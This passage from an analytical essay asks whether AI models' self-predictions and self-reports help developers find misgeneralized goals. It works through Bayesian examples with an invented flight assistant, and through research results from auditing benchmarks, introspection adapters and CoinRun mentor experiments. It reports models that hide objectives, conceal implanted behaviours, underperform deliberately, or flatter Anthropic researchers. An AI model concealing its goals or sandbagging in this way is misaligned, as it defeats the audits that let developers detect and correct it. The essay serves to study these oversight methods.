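By Bayes' rule, the odds after an alarm are the odds before it multiplied by the hit rate divided by the false-report rate. The odds start at 1 to 9, and 30% divided by 5% is 6, so an alarm raises them to 6 to 9. A clean report multiplies the starting odds by 70% divided by 95%, or about 0.74.

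| False reports from sound assistants | Probability after an alarm | Probability after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 40% | 7.6% |
| 15% | 18% | 8.4% |
| 30% | 10% | 10% |

The alarm becomes less useful as false reports rise, and it is useless once sound assistants raise it as often as assistants with misgeneralized goals do. The value of a clean report depends much more on how many misgeneralized goals go unreported. If false reports stay at 5%, assistants with misgeneralized goals would have to raise the alarm about 91% of the time for a clean report to lower the probability of such a goal to 1%.

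If the developers would delay a release at any probability above 20%, an alarm changes their decision but a clean report doesn't, because they would have released at 10% anyway. A clean report would change their decision only if their limit were between 7.6% and 10%.

Asking more questions does not help with an idealizing predictor, because it predicts every time that it will choose the suitable flight. Twenty clean answers from it are no more informative than one. More questions would help if each gave an independent chance of detection. If an assistant with a misgeneralized goal had a 30% chance of revealing it on each of 20 questions, it would reveal it on none of them less than once in a thousand times. False reports, however, may well accumulate. A sound assistant with an independent 5% chance of a false report on each of the 20 questions would make at least one in 64% of cases.

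Self-prediction can be much less accurate if developers use it only to suggest situations to test. Suppose they have written 1,000 booking descriptions, 10 of them distinguishing, and the same rates apply to each description. An assistant with the proxy goal flags about 3 of the 10 and about 50 of the other 990. Developers who run those 53 bookings see the proxy goal about three times, whereas 53 bookings picked at random would include an average of about 0.5 distinguishing bookings. The 50 false reports require 50 extra runs but don't mislead the developers, who can see what the assistant does in each run. The method fails if the assistant flags none of the distinguishing bookings, which is again what an idealizing predictor would do.

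### Rates measured in real models

Some measured rates are far better than the invented ones. *Spilling the Beans* tested agents with a hidden objective, which in one of four tasks was to book only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more. After training on 770 short examples about admitting factual errors, the agents admitted to having a hidden objective nearly every time, and agents without one falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases. At these rates, an agent's denial would lower a 10% probability that it has a hidden objective to well under 1%. But the agents only had to be honest about objectives that the researchers had written into their prompts, and a proxy goal that a model picks up in training isn't written in its prompt.

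Rates for learned behaviours are less impressive. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained new "student" models on the answers of AuditBench models that conceal a behaviour. They hoped that a student would learn the behaviour faster than the habit of concealing it. For two of the 14 behaviours, students pressed to name a goal gave the right one in 97% and 100% of answers. But students of an ordinary model, which had nothing to conceal, claimed the same two behaviours in 16.5% of answers, a ratio of about six to one, as in the invented example. For the other twelve behaviours, the rate of false claims almost never exceeded 1.5%. Most of the false claims seem to come from the pressure in the prompt, since the model already made some before it was trained as a student.

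Shenoy and colleagues tried an introspection adapter on two models that other researchers had trained to underperform deliberately. Ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify such models reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of the models' answers mentioned deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for similar models that don't underperform. If a developer thought there was a 10% chance that a model was deliberately underperforming, one such answer would raise that to about 19%. Developers could learn more by collecting many answers and comparing the overall rate with that of other models. Both underperforming models had a higher rate than any of the others, though two models is a small sample.

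Developers could also train a model to raise more alarms by penalizing it more heavily for missed problems. Chan points out that if a regulator penalizes developers more for underestimating a model's capabilities, they have a strong incentive to overestimate them. A self-predictor trained this way would probably report more false problems for the same reason.

### Asking the model or running it

Developers can check a model's self-prediction only if they can build the distinguishing situation, and in that case they can run the model in it instead of asking. Chan considers a similar objection to having developers forecast the results of evaluations, which is that they could run more evaluations instead. But real-world conditions probably vary too much for anyone to test them all, so developers have to choose which ones to test.

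One reply to the dilemma is that asking a model what it would do takes so little effort that developers could cover far more situations than they could run. But when the behaviour is a single reply to a prompt, running the model takes about as much effort as asking it. Asking saves the most effort on long tasks that involve tools and other people, which take a lot of work to set up. For those tasks, developers would usually have to describe the situation to the model, and Blandfort and Pawar found that self-predictions from descriptions were almost useless.

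In one variant of the test, models chose which of two described situations was more likely to bring out a behaviour. Their choices had a correlation of 0.22 with their actual behaviour, compared with 0.04 when they estimated rates. The higher figure is more relevant to developers deciding which situations to test, because they need only a ranking. But like the other results, it may reflect only general knowledge of AI assistants, which would help little with an unknown proxy goal.

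Self-prediction could also help when a situation is too dangerous or expensive to stage. Developers can't ground an airline to see how the flight assistant rebooks its passengers, but they can write search results full of cancelled flights. Because the assistant deals with the world through text, this may be realistic enough unless it recognizes the test. If developers can't imitate a situation, they can't check the assistant's prediction that it would behave well, so that prediction adds very little. A prediction that it would misbehave could still justify a precaution, such as having a person approve all bookings during a strike, if the precaution is worth taking at a 40% risk.

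The most convincing reply is that a prediction can help developers choose which few situations to run. They don't have to trust the prediction, because the run checks it. In the edit-proposal task in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, for example, the researchers score each proposed edit by running the edited prompt. A single success can be valuable, since adding even a few distinguishing cases to training greatly reduced misgeneralization in CoinRun.

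But the suggestions can also come from a model other than the one under test. Zeng and colleagues produced their training data by having a separate language model propose edits and running the target model on each one. They sent each failed edit back for revision until it worked or they gave up on it. Developers could search for the flight assistant's distinguishing bookings in the same way, without asking the assistant anything. Self-predictions would be worth collecting only if they found cases that an outside model misses.

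### Whether self-reports help auditors

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured which tools help an AI investigator find a model's hidden behaviour. An investigator that could only chat with the model succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Each of these tools used a second model to write many varied inputs for the model under investigation. Depending on the tool, the model under investigation then continued a piece of raw text, wrote the user's next message, or completed an answer that began with chosen words.

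Shenoy and colleagues' adapter scored 59% on the same collection, about as well as the best of these tools. Its lead may be smaller than they reported, because they put the next-best tool at 53% rather than 58.0%.

False reports can also do more harm than wasting a few runs. One tool altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest. The models often claimed misalignment they didn't have, investigators followed these false leads, and their success rate fell to 22.3%. Genuine leads can distract investigators too. Those who read summaries of an earlier automated audit questioned the model about a third as often as those who didn't, and they did slightly worse overall (30.9%). An investigator with a list of worrying self-predictions could also question the model too little.

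Sheshadri and colleagues also found that evidence was easier to collect than to interpret. Some models became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and investigators mistook this for sycophancy even though the summaries described it directly. Investigators might similarly take a self-prediction that the assistant would book the 3 p.m. arrival as a sign that it had misread the timetable.

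In one case, models' output helped investigators choose the right situation to test, even though it didn't predict the models' behaviour. The models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and investigators rarely discovered this by chatting with them. When a tool made the models write user messages, the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. Investigators then compared how the models treated people from different AI companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with one model and 14 of 16 with another.

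This would work less directly for a proxy goal. The flight assistant would presumably write messages from holidaymakers, because those are the customers it saw in training. A developer might notice that none of these customers has a meeting to get to, but would still have to think of a request that distinguishes the proxy goal from the intended one.

Self-reports helped more when the auditor had little other evidence. Prasanna and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 three randomly chosen answers from a model and asked it to describe the hidden behaviour. Claude got at least the topic right in 78% of draws when the answers came from the students, compared with 38% when they came from the models the students had learned from.

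They used only models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Models that learn from transcripts of the behaviour rarely describe it, even before anyone trains them to conceal it. Sheshadri and colleagues' best tools also helped much less with transcript-trained models, and for the hardest group, 9 of 12 tools did worse than plain chat. A proxy goal comes from rewarded or demonstrated behaviour, so it is probably more like behaviour learned from transcripts than behaviour learned from documents.

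Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tested self-reports as a low-effort first check for side effects of training. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of two open models. The people who made these versions had not necessarily meant to change the models' safety. The researchers measured whether each version had become more or less likely to comply with various kinds of harmful requests, then asked it whether it had become safer, riskier or neither. The table shows how often the answer was right for models and kinds of requests that were not used to train the adapters.

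| Method | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Asking the model directly | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Standard introspection adapter | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| Yoshida and colleagues' adapter | 56.3% | 51.9% |
| Classifier on the model's internal activity | 45.0% | 47.1% |

Asking the models directly did worse than guessing. The new adapter, which processes the original model's activity and the changes from fine-tuning separately, beat always giving the most common answer by about 8 percentage points for one model and 1 for the other. That makes it a weak filter, and a developer who skipped the full safety tests whenever a model reported no change would miss many changes. The simple classifier did better than the adapter on average when the models were familiar and only the kinds of request were new. But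 it can't describe a change in words, as the adapter can, and an investigator would need that description to choose which tests to run.

### Running the model in similar situations

Developers who can't build the exact situation can run the model in ones that resemble it. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, this was the most expensive method, and its results had an average correlation of only 0.14 with actual behaviour, though the correlation reached 0.56 on the scenarios involving blackmail and similar harms.

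The main advantage of running the model in similar situations is that this requires no self-knowledge. If developers test the flight assistant on invented company bookings, it will choose the cheapest flight whatever it would have predicted. But the invented bookings may leave out whatever makes the proxy goal matter. For example, the cheapest flight may always land in time. Self-predictions from descriptions have the same weakness, so running similar situations is the better choice when the stakes justify the extra work. The ranking from paired descriptions could help developers decide which situations to build.

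### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Developers could also accept that they won't find every distinguishing situation in advance, and have the model ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They put an agent with the usual training in levels where the coin had been moved. Whenever a measure of uncertainty or unfamiliarity crossed a threshold, a mentor agent that had trained on such levels chose the next move.

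Over 1,000 levels, asking for help always beat going without it, but no method of choosing when to ask beat asking at random moments. Methods based on how sure the agent was of its next move did clearly worse than random, because the agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests worked well because they brought in the mentor earlier in the level. A detector trained to recognize unusual observations did about as well as random when it used the agent's internal activity, and less well when it used the raw image.

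The researchers tested how much better the timing could be by training controllers on the new levels to decide when to call the mentor. This wouldn't be possible in practice, because it requires access to the unfamiliar situations beforehand. A controller that saw the screen called the mentor 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. A controller that saw only the agent's internal activity called less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%). It seems to have learned to call the mentor near ledges, where coins often lay. The researchers conclude that the agent's internal activity doesn't represent the coin.

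The flight assistant might do better than the CoinRun agent, since a language model probably represents a noon deadline even if the deadline doesn't affect its choice. But the deadline shouldn't make the assistant less certain of its next action, because the cheapest flight is just as easy to identify. Uncertainty about what to do is therefore a poor signal of goal misgeneralization.

Unlike self-predictions, requests for help don't require anyone to think of the situation in advance, but they take up a supervisor's time. After the move to company bookings, where 90% of cases distinguish the goals, an assistant that asked whenever it should would leave most of the work to a person.

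### Using novelty to check self-predictions

Detecting novelty can also show when to trust a self-prediction less. Developers could compare each situation they ask about with the checked cases, and give the model's answer less weight the less the situation resembles them. In the invented example, a clean report multiplies the odds of a misgeneralized goal by 0.74. If the booking is unlike anything in the checked cases, developers don't know the right multiplier and should keep it close to 1, which leaves the probability near 10%. They should also give an alarm less weight when the situation is unfamiliar, but if they can run the situation, following up the alarm takes little effort.

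A novelty detector doesn't show what the model would do. A traveller with a noon meeting and a traveller with a cello may both be unlike any earlier customer, yet the assistant might book the wrong flight only for the one with the meeting. Developers would still have to run the assistant on both requests to find out.

The detector can also miss the feature that matters. Trinh and colleagues suggest that moved coins are hard to detect in the raw image because a coin takes up so few pixels. A detector that uses the model's internal activity may fail because the model never learned to represent a feature that is irrelevant to its proxy goal. The detector would then classify the situation as familiar, and developers would trust the self-prediction where it is most likely to be wrong. They could reduce this risk by applying the detector to the description or to another model's internal activity.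 The controller that saw the screen shows that the information can be available, but it was trained on levels with moved coins, and developers looking for an unknown proxy goal would have no such examples.
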